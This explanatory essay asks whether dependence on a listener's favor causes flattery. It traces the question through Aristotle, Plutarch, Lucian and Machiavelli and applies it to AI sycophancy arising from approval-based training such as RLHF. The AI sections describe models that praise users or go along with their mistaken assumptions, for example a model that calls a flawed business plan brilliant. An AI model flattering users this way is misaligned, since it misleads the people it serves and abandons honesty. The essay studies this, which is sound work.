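# Dependence on the Listener's Favor as a Cause of Flattery, from Patrons to AI Trained on Approval

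## What flattery, dependence on favor and approval training are

Flattery is praise or agreement that a speaker offers because it pleases the listener, whether or not it is true or deserved. The classic example is a dinner guest who calls his host's clumsy poems brilliant. A newer one is a chatbot that calls a user's business plan brilliant despite an obvious flaw. An old explanation for the guest's flattery is that he relies on the host for dinner, and perhaps for rent, and a host who dislikes an honest opinion can stop inviting him. A chatbot doesn't need food or housing, but the companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's approval, which makes the kinds of answers people rate highly more likely and the kinds they rate poorly less likely. The question is whether the old explanation is right about people, and whether training on approval puts a machine in a similar position.

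That position is dependence on favor, in which the listener can give or withhold, at his own discretion, something the speaker needs. A poor guest with a pension that nobody can revoke may enjoy his host's dinners, but he does not depend on the host's favor because he can live without them. The host is a patron, a rich or powerful person who supports others in return for service, company or praise. The link between dependence and flattery goes back at least to Athenian comedy and philosophy. *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory*, an article on the history of the idea, describes the Greek *kolax*, or flatterer, as someone who relies on others and so has to praise them, especially if they are wealthy or powerful.

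### Flatterers and obsequious people

In the chapter *Of agreeableness* in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes people who praise everything and object to nothing, because they think they should never give pain to anyone they meet. Their opposites, the cross and contentious, object to everything. Aristotle commends the person between these extremes, who goes along with others when he ought to, refuses when going along would be shameful or harmful, and will cause a small pain now for the sake of a great pleasure later. Aristotle has no name for this character but thinks it closest to friendliness without affection, since it extends to strangers.

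He then divides the people who are always pleasant by their motive. Someone who aims only to please is obsequious, while someone who does it for profit, "in the way of money or of money's worth", is a flatterer. At the dinner table the two may say the same thing about the poems. If the profit disappeared, the obsequious man would go on praising them, but the flatterer would have no reason to.

Defining flattery as praise that a speaker offers because it pleases is broader than Aristotle's definition, because it includes people who flatter without hoping to profit as well as those who do. The broader definition is better for testing explanations. If flattery is by definition done for profit, then "nobody flatters without hope of profit" is true whatever anyone observes.

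Aristotle's flatterer need not depend on anybody. Aristotle defines him by his pursuit of gain, meaning what a speaker can get by pleasing the listener, and people pursue gains they do not need. A comfortable man who courts a rich widow for a place in her will fits this definition, even if he could live just as well without her money. *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory* argues that flattery usually belongs to an unequal relationship and usually serves as a means to an end, but that either can occur without the other. In Aesop's fable, the fox praises the crow's voice until the crow sings and drops its cheese, though the crow has no power over the fox.

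The listener's taste for flattery matters too, along with the speaker's need and gain. Aristotle attributed this taste to self-love, a theme that Plutarch later took up in an essay on flatterers. Flattery works only if the listener likes it. A penniless guest whose host despises compliments is as dependent as any other guest, but he does best to be candid. In most stories about patrons, need, gain and taste occur together: the guests cannot do without the great man, stand to get a good deal from him, and know that he likes to hear his poems praised. These stories therefore fit the rival explanations as well as they fit the dependence explanation.

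### A strong and a weak thesis

The strong form of the dependence thesis holds that people flatter only when they depend on the listener's favor. A single well-attested counterexample would refute it, such as a speaker who needs nothing the listener controls but still praises bad poems because the praise pleases the listener. The comfortable man who hopes to inherit may be one, and so may Aristotle's obsequious person, if such people exist. A dependent guest who speaks his mind is not a counterexample, because the strong form treats dependence as necessary for flattery, not as sufficient.

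"Need" has to mean more than a wish here, such as a need for something whose loss would leave the speaker seriously worse off and which he cannot easily get elsewhere. A defender of the thesis might use the word more broadly and answer that the obsequious man needs to be liked. But if every wish counts as a need, "dependence" means little more than having a motive, and the thesis no longer has anything particular to do with patrons and dinners.

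The weak form holds that more dependence brings more flattery, other things being equal. It can be tested only by comparing cases. Suppose a poor guest and a comfortable one both hope for the same gift from the same host. If the weak form is right, the poor guest will praise the host's poems more. If the two praise them equally, the hope of gain explains the flattery and need adds nothing. If the poor guest praises them less, that is strong evidence against the weak form. A finding that poor guests flatter more than rich ones would be only modest support until someone had shown that the poor guests did not also expect larger gifts.

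### Sycophancy

AI researchers usually use the term sycophancy, which roughly means a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise users when it should correct them. The Greek *sykophantēs* meant an accuser or slanderer, according to Merriam-Webster's entry for *sycophant*, and the sense of servile flatterer did not appear in English until the sixteenth century. According to the Oxford English Dictionary, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, the popular story that the original sycophants informed on illegal exporters of figs "cannot be substantiated".

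Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, gathered definitions of "sycophancy" from five online dictionaries, and most mention both a powerful or important listener and some advantage for the speaker. They also report a popular definition among AI researchers, a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, which mentions neither the user's rank nor any gain for the model. Researchers have not settled on a definition, however. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers measure several different things under one name, and suggest plainer terms such as "agreeableness bias" where nobody has asked how people perceive the answers.

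Users are often right, so agreement alone does not make an answer sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that must all be met: the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of himself; the answer shifts toward that cue; and the shift compromises what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving out a needed correction. Suppose a user assumes that his shop will turn a profit in its first month. A model that builds him a budget on that assumption without questioning it meets all three conditions, even if every sum in the budget is correct. A model that says starting a business is frightening and then questions the assumption does not, because warmth by itself is not sycophancy.

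Praise needs separate treatment, because a model can reject a plan and still gush over the person who wrote it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define the excess as the amount by which the praise in an answer exceeds the praise the situation warrants:

excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

Warranted praise rises with the gap between the quality of a contribution and what one would expect from that person. Congratulating a child on adding five and five may be fine, but congratulating a mathematics professor on it is excessive. The measure scores only excess praise, so an answer that praises too little scores zero. By design, it ignores motive, which limits its use for testing whether dependence causes flattery. A guest who flatters a host about good poems would also score zero, even if he would have said the same about bad ones. To detect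 this, an observer has to vary the quality of the poems or the guest's dependence and see whether the praise changes.

*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) argues that language models should not be called sycophantic, because a sycophant by definition acts for advantage and a model has no interests and no idea of advantage. The paper proposes calling models "complacent", meaning that they fail to challenge what users tell them, and keeping "sycophantic" for people, including developers who keep users comfortable so that they come back. On this view a model is neither Aristotle's flatterer nor his obsequious man, because both aim to please.

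The objection is fair against anyone who thinks a chatbot is scheming, but it is weaker against the comparison with the guest. "Because it pleases the listener" can describe a cause as well as a motive, just as a flower has its color because color attracts bees, though the flower has no plan. If an answer is common because answers like it pleased people during training, it fits the definition of flattery in the causal sense, and the question about dependence remains open. "Complacent" is also an awkward word for a model that calls a plan brilliant without being asked.

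### How an assistant is made

The claim that dependence on favor causes flattery in AI rests on the details of training. An assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a base model, a neural network that developers have pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

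Developers next fine-tune the base model on example answers. The task is still to predict the next token, but each text is now a question followed by a good reply written by a person or another model. Nobody rates the model's own answers at this stage. The examples can still reflect the taste of whoever wrote or chose them, and a model trained on ingratiating replies can learn to imitate them.

Approval enters the standard recipe at the next step, when people compare answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks which is better, often on a scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a simple choice between answers. Lambert notes that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives.

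Raters cannot read every answer that training will produce, so developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r. In the usual version, which goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

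If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that the rater is equally likely to pick either. If answer A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the rater picks it is 73 percent, and if it scores two points higher, 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. If raters often pick the answer that compliments the user, compliments will raise the score, and the formula has no term for why the raters picked it.

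Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The assistant answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model is only an approximation, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The algorithm therefore maximizes

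average score − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved and β sets the price of moving. A low β or a long run means more optimization pressure: training pushes the assistant harder toward whatever scores well.

The sequence from comparisons to reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is the standard form of approval training, which means any adjustment of a model toward answers that people rate highly or prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that companies usually run the sequence more than once. They keep collecting preferences and updating reward models, so the relation between a model and its raters continues.

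### Whose approval

Professional workforces produce most of the comparison data for the best-known models, according to Lambert. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers from outside platforms who help with "preference selection" in a process aimed at the values in a written constitution. Paid raters have instructions to follow and earn the same wage whether or not they like an answer, and they are not flattered when an answer praises a stranger's business plan.

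Rating changes when the rater also wrote the question, an arrangement that may be called author-coupled rating. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether different people should write the questions and rate the answers to avoid sycophancy. Separating the two jobs is awkward in long conversations, because someone has to choose an answer before the next message can be written.

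A user who clicks the thumbs-up under a verdict on his own business plan is much more like the host with his poems. He has no instructions, rates only when he feels like it, and is judging an opinion of his own work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra signal. The weights matter as much as the choice of signals, since a signal with a small weight may have little effect on the finished model.

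Some rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. In Lambert's example, a user asks for a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. A short test runs the program, checks among other things that the tenth number is 55, and returns a reward of 1 if every check passes and 0 if any fails. Complimenting the user in the accompanying text doesn't raise the reward. In the terms used for the dinner guest, a checkable reward offers gain that doesn't depend on a listener's taste, which makes it a useful contrast to approval.

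Approval training can also use a model's scores in place of people's ratings. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant, took its prompts from a public collection of human preferences but ignored the preferences and took every score from an existing reward model. Other developers use a language model as the judge. Any preference the original raters had for agreement may persist in these substitutes, even though no person rates the new model's answers.

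Gain and taste thus have clear counterparts in training, namely the score an answer can earn and the rater's liking for agreement. Need has no such obvious counterpart, since a low score doesn't leave a model without food or housing. Saying that a habit of answering "depends" on approval, because training weakens habits that score badly, stretches the word far beyond the guest's need for rent money. The company is a closer match, since it needs customers. The timing also differs. The guest praises the man who will feed him, while a chatbot may praise a user who never rates anything, because of ratings that other people gave months before.

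If approval training stands in for dependence, the strong thesis predicts that models without approval training won't flatter. If a model trained only on ordinary text and checkable tasks still praised bad business plans to please the people who wrote them, that would count against the strong thesis. The weak thesis predicts that models will flatter more as approval gets more weight in the reward. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model on the same prompts, change only that weight, and check whether the copies trained with a higher weight praise bad plans more.

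## Plutarch on the flatterer's gain and the listener's self-love

Around AD 100 the Greek biographer and essayist Plutarch wrote *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend* for Gaius Julius Antiochus Philopappus, who came from the royal family of Commagene, a small kingdom in what is now Turkey. As a wealthy patron of art and literature, Philopappus had reason to worry about flatterers. Plutarch was on friendly terms with him and attended at least one of his great dinners.

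The essay teaches patrons how to detect flatterers. Plutarch discusses causes only in passing, usually to explain why a patron should suspect one companion more than another. He says much about what attracts flatterers and how they behave, but very little about how they support themselves, which matters most for the dependence thesis.

### The listener's self-love

Plutarch starts with the listener. Following Plato, he argues that a man who loves himself cannot judge himself honestly. Such a man naturally wants good qualities, but he also comes to believe that he has them, which is dangerous. Everyone is therefore his own greatest flatterer, and is glad when someone else's praise confirms his opinion of himself. A flatterer can easily persuade a host who already half believes that his own poems are good. Later in the essay, Plutarch advises readers to examine their own faults so that self-love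 doesn't make them vulnerable to flatterers.

When Plutarch speaks of a man flattering himself, he is describing a readiness to believe praise. This self-love explains why flattery works, and therefore why someone who wants something might try it. It doesn't refute the strong form of the dependence thesis, though literal self-flattery would, because the man wouldn't be seeking anyone's favor.

Aristotle had given two reasons why people like flatterers. In *Rhetoric*, he argues that what resembles us is pleasant to us, and nobody resembles a man more than he resembles himself. So we are all fond of ourselves and of whatever is ours, including our own words and deeds, and that is why we usually like our flatterers. In Book 8 of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that most people love honor, and because being loved feels much like being honored, they would rather be loved than love. A flatterer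 suits them because he is, or pretends to be, a friend in an inferior position, and seems to give more love than he gets. This passage is about honor, but *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory* cites it for the view that people love flatterers because they love themselves, which is the argument in *Rhetoric*.

A host who loves honor wants people to look up to him, so a guest who ranks below him gives him part of what he wants before saying a word about the poems. A translator's note to this passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* explains the inferior friend as the one who gets more than he gives and makes up the difference in affection or esteem. On that reading, the guest offers praise in return for his dinner. This comes close to the dependence thesis, except that the words "or pretends to be" allow for a flatterer who only acts inferior and may need nothing from the host.

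Neither self-love nor love of honor can explain why some people have many flatterers and others have none. If everybody loves himself and self-love attracts flatterers, a vain cobbler ought to have as many as a vain king.

### Where flatterers gather

Plutarch observes that flattery turns up in great houses, not among the poor or obscure, and sometimes brings down kingdoms. He compares flatterers to the vermin that leave a dying person when the blood they feed on loses its vitality. Flatterers crowd around fame and power, and slink away when fortune changes. An older English translation, *How to know a flatterer from a friend*, calls the vermin lice and says flatterers avoid business "where there is nothing to be got".

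When lice leave a body, this shows only that the body had something they wanted and no longer has it. A louse looks like the perfect dependent because it lives on blood, but if anything, one that can move to another body depends less on the first. Similarly, a flatterer who leaves a ruined patron and appears a month later at someone else's table may need some patron, but he could evidently get what he needed elsewhere.

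Plutarch's remark about the poor has a similar limit. He observes that flatterers gather around rich listeners, who can give them something, rather than poor ones, but he doesn't compare needy speakers with comfortable ones.

The story of Perseus, the last king of Macedon, is the nearest thing to an experiment in the essay. While Perseus prospered, Plutarch writes, his companions Euctus and Eulaeus went along with his every mood. After the Romans defeated him at Pydna in 168 BC and he fled, the same two men reproached him for everything he had done, until he stabbed them both to death. The killings suggest that he liked criticism no better than before, but he had lost the power to do anything for the two men. The story is therefore decent evidence that his favor had kept them agreeable.

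This case doesn't show whether the two companions flattered the king out of need or for gain, because after his defeat he could neither feed them nor make them richer. They may also have feared him while he reigned, though any fear that remained after the defeat evidently did not restrain them.

Plutarch has a more general explanation for such reversals. Many people lack the courage to correct a friend who is prospering, and when he falls, their frank speech pours out like a stream that had been held back. He thinks they enjoy this because of the friend's former disdain and their own weakness. This is as close as he comes to the dependence thesis, because it implies that people in a weak position keep their critical opinions to themselves. But he doesn't say whether this weakness is poverty, low rank or mere timidity.

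Plutarch had heard that when Plato came to Syracuse and its ruler, Dionysius, developed a passion for philosophy, so many men drew geometrical diagrams in the palace that it filled with dust. When Plato fell out of favor and Dionysius went back to wine and women, everyone else lost interest in geometry too. Dionysius was as powerful as before, and his courtiers presumably needed him and stood to gain from him just as much, so only the change in his taste can explain why they switched.

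The essay also repeats the philosopher Carneades' saying that the sons of kings and rich men learn nothing properly except how to ride. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling partners let them win, but a horse throws anybody who can't ride. Though Carneades may not have intended it, the example also shows that dependence alone does not produce flattery. The horse depends on its owner for food more completely than any teacher does, but it does not connect pleasing him with being fed. To become a flatterer, a dependent must also respond in some way to the link between pleasing someone and being rewarded.

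### The hungry guest and the serious friend

Plutarch next sets aside the people who fit the dependence explanation best. Most people, he says, think of flatterers as the men who start talking as soon as the water comes round for washing hands, and who show their bad manners after one dish and one glass of wine. According to a note in the translation, some of these men were too poor to keep a servant and carried their own oil to the baths. Plutarch adds the example of Melanthius, who lived at the table of the tyrant Alexander of Pherae. When people asked Melanthius how Alexander had died, he answered that the blow had gone through Alexander's ribs and into Melanthius's own belly. Melanthius clearly depended on Alexander's favor, but Plutarch sees no need to argue against such a man, since anyone can see that he is a flatterer.

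The flatterer Plutarch warns against is usually sober and always busy. He wants to know every secret, and he plays the friend as gravely as an actor in a tragedy. He never hangs around the kitchen or checks the sundial to see whether it is nearly dinner time. Plutarch insists that he is different from a parasite, a man who lives by eating at other people's tables. Some comic verses describe a creature that is all belly and walks on its teeth, and Plutarch says that whoever applied them to the flatterer knew nothing about flatterers, because they describe a parasite. *How to know a flatterer from a friend* blurs this distinction by calling the flatterer a "parasite" too, even in the passage about lice. A reader of that version could easily think the lice stand for the hungry guests Plutarch excludes.

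The serious friend would be a counterexample to the strong form of the dependence thesis if he needed nothing from the patron, but Plutarch never establishes that. The modern translator's introduction mentions flatterers "of a higher standing", but Plutarch describes only the man's conduct, not his income. In a later chapter, Plutarch compares the flatterer to an ape, which can't guard a house, carry a load or pull a plow, and so has to put up with being laughed at. The flatterer likewise can't help anyone with money or in a quarrel, so he arranges dinners and love affairs. This suggests that he has few resources of his own.

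Alcibiades, the Athenian politician and general, is a more promising counterexample. Plutarch calls him the greatest of the flatterers and demagogues. To win people's favor, he joked and kept racing horses in Athens; cropped his hair and bathed in cold water in Sparta; fought and drank in Thrace; and lived in luxury with the Persian governor Tissaphernes. He was too rich to need to flatter for his meals. But he badly needed his hosts' protection abroad, since he came to Sparta as a fugitive from a trial in Athens and later fled from the Spartans to Tissaphernes. His years in Athens are better evidence, because there he sought popularity and office, gains a rich man can live without.

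Aristotle's remarks on servility at first seem to support the dependence thesis. In the chapter *Of high-mindedness*, he says that a man who claims great honors and deserves them can't shape his life to suit anyone except a friend, because that would be servile. He concludes that flatterers are slavish and that "men of low natures become flatterers". Translators disagree about who these people are. In another version of *The Nicomachean Ethics* they lack self-respect, and in the one that *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory* quotes they are "inferior people".

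The remark comes fairly close to the dependence thesis if it is about rank. If it is about character, need does not explain flattery, since a proud beggar will not flatter and a rich man without self-respect will. The rest of the chapter supports the second reading, because Aristotle says that people with wealth and power but no virtue are not truly high-minded. He also says that the high-minded man is ashamed to receive benefits and hardly ever asks for favors, so the same pride that keeps him from flattering keeps him from depending on anyone. Even if most flatterers are dependents, a servile character might have caused both the flattery and the dependence.

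### Which of Plutarch's tests bear on the cause

Most of the essay consists of ways to catch a flatterer, and only some of them help to explain him. In one, the patron pretends to change his mind. If he condemns a way of life he used to praise, Plutarch says, the flatterer will condemn it too and claim to have thought so for a long time. In another, the patron offers absurd advice and senseless corrections to see whether the man calls them all excellent. Both tests can show that merit doesn't produce the praise, but Aristotle's obsequious person, who seeks no gain, would fail them as badly as a man who wants an inheritance.

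Plutarch thinks it more revealing to ask whether a companion's services aim to please or to help. Suppose a man is afraid of getting a headache from too much food and drink. A friend tells him to be careful, while a flatterer drags him off to the baths and orders some new dish. A friend also insists on sharing expense and danger and asks to be left out of anything disgraceful. A flatterer makes excuses when the work is hard or dangerous but will run any shameful errand. This could mean that he weighs what he gives against what he expects to get, which would suggest that he flatters for gain. But Plutarch also says that the flatterer is no good at hard work, so he may make excuses only because he would be useless at it.

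The flatterer's jealousy is better evidence about motive, because it distinguishes him from someone who only wants to please. Plutarch compares him to a painter who made a wretched picture of some cocks and told his servant to keep real cocks away from it. The flatterer likewise tries to keep true friends away from the patron, and if he can't, he fawns on them in public and slanders them in private. Medius, the leader of Alexander the Great's flatterers, taught the others that slander leaves a scar even when the victim recovers. An obsequious person, who can't bear to give pain to anyone, would have no reason to do this, but a man competing for a limited supply of favor would, whether he needed the favor or merely wanted it.

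The flatterer who criticizes is the hardest to recognize. Plutarch explains that people take frankness for the language of friendship, so the flatterer imitates it, much as a cook adds something bitter to a dish that would otherwise be too sweet. His criticism "winks while it frowns". When someone asks him to look over a wretched piece of writing, he complains that the paper is rough and the copyist careless. The writer can then feel that he has an honest critic, though he has heard nothing against the writing itself.

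A flatterer gains from imitating frankness only if the listener cares who is praising him. Aristotle makes this point in *Book 8*, where he says that people who want honor from good and knowledgeable judges want it to confirm their own opinion of themselves. Praise from a man who obviously needs his dinner confirms very little, and much less than the same praise from someone who seems independent and found fault with the listener's paper last week. A clever flatterer therefore has good reason to hide his needs.

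This makes the essay a poor source of evidence about need. Patrons dismiss, or at least stop believing, flatterers who are visibly in need, so the ones who last are those who appear to need nothing. Some of these may really be comfortable, while others may be desperate and hiding it. Plutarch puts his reader in the position of the patron, who cannot tell them apart.

### A patron who pays for praise

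Plutarch thinks most kings and rich men want their friends to sing the same tune, like the chorus in a tragedy. They detest people who stand up to them for their own good, but they let people who try to please them into their homes and even tell them their secrets. Dion fell into disfavor with Dionysius, and Samius with Philip, because they showed distress at their friends' wrongdoing, and Plutarch says this eventually destroyed them.

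A patron who chooses his company in this way can fill his house with flatterers even if no guest ever changes his behavior, because the blunt guests leave or lose their places and the agreeable ones stay. Suppose a rich host has sent home ten honest men and kept ten flatterers who are just as poor. A visitor who saw only the flatterers might wrongly conclude that poverty had taught them to flatter.

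Plutarch quotes some lines of Euripides in which the speaker asks for a beggar, or someone even worse off, who will put fear aside and say what he believes out of love. This honest friend is about as needy as a man can be. His fear is some evidence for the weak form of the dependence thesis, since it suggests that candor comes harder to a beggar. But Plutarch's complaint is that hardly any rich man or king would ask for such a friend, rather than that too few beggars would speak honestly.

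Plutarch also aims his remedy at the listener, telling Philopappus to root out self-love and conceit. He never suggests giving the guests a secure income so that they can speak honestly, though the essay describes one gift that might have that effect. The philosopher Arcesilaus discovered that Apelles of Chios was ill and poor, visited him, and slipped some money under his pillow while straightening it. Plutarch tells the story to show that a friend does good without advertising it. Help of this kind relieves a man's need without drawing praise in return, because he doesn't know whom to thank, although Apelles guessed at once.

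Plutarch's cases support the explanation that people flatter a listener when he has something they want and gives it to those who praise him. After Pydna, Perseus still hated criticism, but he had nothing left to give, and the praise stopped. A patron as rich as Perseus had been, but who kept his gifts for friends who corrected him, would give his guests no reason to praise bad poems, even if they badly needed their dinner.

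## Other writers on patrons, courts and markets

Plutarch wrote for patrons and told them to cure their own vanity. Other writers described dinners from the guest's point of view, and several blamed what the guest said on his dependence on the host. The shortest version of this charge is an old joke about vegetables.

### Diogenes and Aristippus

Diogenes of Sinope, the most famous Cynic philosopher, owned almost nothing and begged for much of his food. Aristippus of Cyrene, a follower of Socrates who thought pleasure the goal of life, spent part of his career at the court of Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse. Diogenes Laertius, a much later biographer, describes a meeting between the two in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition). The Cynic was washing dirt off his vegetables when Aristippus walked by. He jeered that Aristippus would not have paid court to kings if he had learned to live on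 such food. Aristippus replied that Diogenes would not be washing vegetables if he knew how to associate with people.

According to the jeer, a man pays court to kings because he needs what they supply, and he can stop by needing less. The reply is that paying court is a skill, and a man who lacks it has to live on vegetables.

Diogenes Laertius tells the story again in his life of Diogenes the Cynic, with Plato in Aristippus's place. Plato speaks first, and the Cynic gets the last word. Because the speakers and the winner change between versions, the anecdote is poor evidence that either conversation took place, but it is better evidence that people argued about dependence and flattery, with good retorts on both sides.

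The Roman poet Horace, who owed much of his own comfort to a patron, thought Aristippus wiser than the Cynic. In a verse letter to a young man named Scaeva, in *The Epistles* (2005 translation), he gives Aristippus a fuller reply. Aristippus says that the Cynic plays the fool for the public, while he himself does it for his own benefit and gets a horse to ride and a prince to feed him. The Cynic, he says, begs for scraps and ranks below whoever gives them, though he boasts that he needs nobody.

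The reply has some force, since Diogenes admitted that he fawned on people who gave him things. But in other anecdotes he was a rude beggar. He told a miser who was slow to give that he was asking for food, not for funeral expenses. When a bad-tempered man said he would give if Diogenes could persuade him, Diogenes answered that he would rather have persuaded the man to hang himself. His freedom to insult a giver may have come as much from having many other people in Athens to ask as from his simple diet.

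Aristippus is a possible counterexample to the strong form of the dependence thesis, because he seems to have needed the court less than most people there. One of his contemporaries remarked that he alone could wear fine robes or go in rags. Horace agrees, adding that the Cynic would sooner freeze than put on an expensive cloak. Yet Aristippus apparently wanted gains he could have lived without. When Dionysius spat on him, he put up with it and observed that fishermen let the sea soak them for the sake of a small fish. He also threw himself at the tyrant's feet to win a favor for a friend, and then blamed Dionysius for having his ears in his feet.

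But courting a patron is not the same as flattering him. When Dionysius pressed Aristippus to talk philosophy, Aristippus said it was ridiculous for the tyrant to learn from him what to say yet instruct him when to say it. Dionysius sent him to the end of the table, and Aristippus remarked that the tyrant must have wanted to honor the last place. In these stories he grovels and jokes much more than he praises. Perhaps he could be frank because he was free to leave, as the weak form of the thesis would predict.

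Horace also advises Scaeva to keep quiet about his needs. A guest who complains that his sister has no dowry and that his farm can't feed the family is really begging for food. His neighbor then begs too, and the patron splits the gift between them. Horace's advice is tactical, since begging gets the guest less, whereas Plutarch's clever flatterer hid his needs to make his praise believable.

### Lucian's hired scholars

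The Greek satirist Lucian, who wrote in the second century AD, described dependence in much more detail. In an essay that one English translation calls *The Dependent Scholar*, he warns his friend Timocles against taking a salaried post as a resident scholar in a rich Roman's house. He follows such a man from his first interview to his dismissal.

At the interview, the great man asks questions while the candidate's rivals and enemies look on. The candidate can't take his eyes off the great man's face. A smile raises his hopes, and any sign of contempt ends them. He believes no other house will take him if this one rejects him.

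Once the scholar has won his place, the patron avoids naming a salary. He invites the scholar to treat everything in the house as his own, hints at presents on feast days, and adds that a man of culture ought to be above money. An old hanger-on then proposes a tiny sum. The vagueness matters because the patron would owe a fixed salary whatever the scholar thought of the patron's poems, but can withhold a present whenever he likes. Even the salary arrives in small coins, and to get it the scholar has to flatter and plead with the patron and humor his steward.

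Silence soon becomes dangerous too. In *De mercede* (1921), a more literal translation of the same essay, Lucian warns that the scholar runs "no little risk" if a servant whispers that he alone failed to praise the mistress's page when the boy danced. So the scholar must croak like a stranded frog, lead the applause, and add a well-chosen compliment when the others fall silent. When the patron recites his own poetry at dinner, the scholar must invent new kinds of praise. Lucian jokes that if he holds back, he goes straight to the quarries of Dionysius for envy and plotting. According to an old story, Dionysius, a tyrant, had sent the poet Philoxenus there for disliking the tyrant's verses.

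The scholar is bad at flattery. He complains that nobody trained him for it and that he is competing with professionals. The patron finds him sour when he looks serious and disgusting when he smiles. A man in need may have a reason to flatter but lack the skill, so the number of successful compliments would be a poor measure of how much the guests needed the meal.

Yet Lucian denies that need drives scholars into these posts. Some plead poverty, and he answers that the pay leaves them as poor as before. Others plead old age or illness, and he answers that the work would exhaust a healthy man. He thinks they are really drawn by luxury, since they could still have lived on wild herbs and spring water but wanted fine food and fragrant wine. His answer about poverty is weaker than he thinks, because a job that leaves a man poor may still be all that keeps him from hunger.

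Greed may explain why the scholar takes the post, but it need not explain why he stays. Years of late dinners and early mornings ruin his health, he forgets what he once knew, and he acquires an appetite he can't afford. When the patron throws him out on some false charge, nobody else will hire him. He could have walked away at the beginning, when he fit Aristotle's definition of a flatterer, but near the end of his career he has become dependent, as the dependence thesis describes.

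Lucian had never held a post in a great house when he wrote *De mercede*. He explains at the start that he relied on men still in service and on others who had escaped, whom he trusted more, and that he filled the gaps by inference. Such witnesses can report that the patron rewarded praise and punished silence, but they can't know how much they would have flattered in the same post if they had had a private income. Scholars who had been happy in great houses may also have had less to tell him.

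As an old man, Lucian took a salaried post in the Roman administration of Egypt. In *Apologia* (1959 edition) he imagines a friend, Sabinus, laughing at him for it. He considers pleading fate, admiration for his patron, or old age, illness and poverty, but rejects these excuses. He argues instead that the people he had pitied endured slavery in private houses, whereas he does public work for a salary from the emperor. He adds that everyone works for some reward, and that even the emperor receives praise, statues and temples.

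Lucian has a point about the work, since he prepared court cases and kept accurate records of the proceedings, which a clerk can do well whether or not anyone likes him. But he also hoped to be promoted, perhaps to take charge of a province, and that would presumably depend on somebody's favor. He also praises rulers' continual care for the public good while on the emperor's payroll, which makes his independence look more doubtful.

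### Advisers at court

Unlike Lucian, the Florentine official Niccolò Machiavelli offered help to a patron who wanted honest company, in a chapter of *The Prince*, written around 1513. Like Plutarch, he thought flatterers succeed because people are too pleased with themselves. He argued that a prince can keep flatterers away only by letting people know that the truth doesn't offend him, but that if everyone feels free to tell him the truth, they stop respecting him.

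Machiavelli's solution is for the prince to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only about what he asks. The prince should ask them about everything, listen patiently and then decide for himself. Each adviser should know that the more freely he speaks, the more the prince will favor him. The prince should show his anger if he learns that someone has held back the truth.

These advisers depend on the prince as much as any flatterer does. Machiavelli relies on that dependence because he thinks men prove false unless something forces them to be honest. If his plan works, dependence can produce frank speech as well as flattery.

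Machiavelli admits that the plan requires a prince who can recognize good advice. He says that a foolish prince cannot see through advisers who each pursue their own interests, and that if the prince relies on a single prudent man instead, that man will soon take his state. A foolish prince who rewards frankness may also get a convincing imitation of it, as when Plutarch's flatterer criticizes the paper and the copyist instead of the writing.

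Baldassare Castiglione, a diplomat and courtier of the same period, included a harsher view of princes in *The Book of the Courtier*, a dialogue set at the court of Urbino. One speaker, Federico, says a courtier should never seek favor by dishonorable means. Another, Calmeta, replies that honorable means take longer and are less certain, because princes now love only those who use dishonorable ones. Federico objects that this would make all the princes of the day wicked, when several are good. His answer does not address what an honest man should do under a wicked prince.

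A third speaker, Gonzaga, complains that a prince may reject the most virtuous man in the world on a whim, and that the whole court will then copy the prince. According to Cambridge University Library's *The Fickle Prince*, Castiglione added the last of the dialogue's four books partly to explain what use a perfect courtier is to a foolish prince. Castiglione's answer is that the courtier pleases the prince in order to improve him. He mixes virtue with pleasures, as doctors sweeten the rim of a cup so that a sick child will drink bitter medicine.

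In *Flattery and the History of Political Thought* (2018), the political theorist Daniel Kapust contrasts Castiglione's approach with Machiavelli's. *Review of Flattery and the history of political thought* (Tillyris, 2018) describes Kapust's Castiglione as captivating in order to instruct. His Machiavelli tries to captivate through the instruction itself, avoiding ornament and openly displaying what he knows.

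Castiglione's courtier eventually tells the prince something unwelcome, so he is not simply a flatterer, though anyone who saw him only while he was being pleasant would take him for one. He has to keep the prince's favor to teach him anything, so the prince's taste still limits how much unwelcome advice he can give. A timid courtier could go on pleasing the prince for years, telling himself that the right moment to speak hadn't come.

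### Adam Smith on fawning and customers

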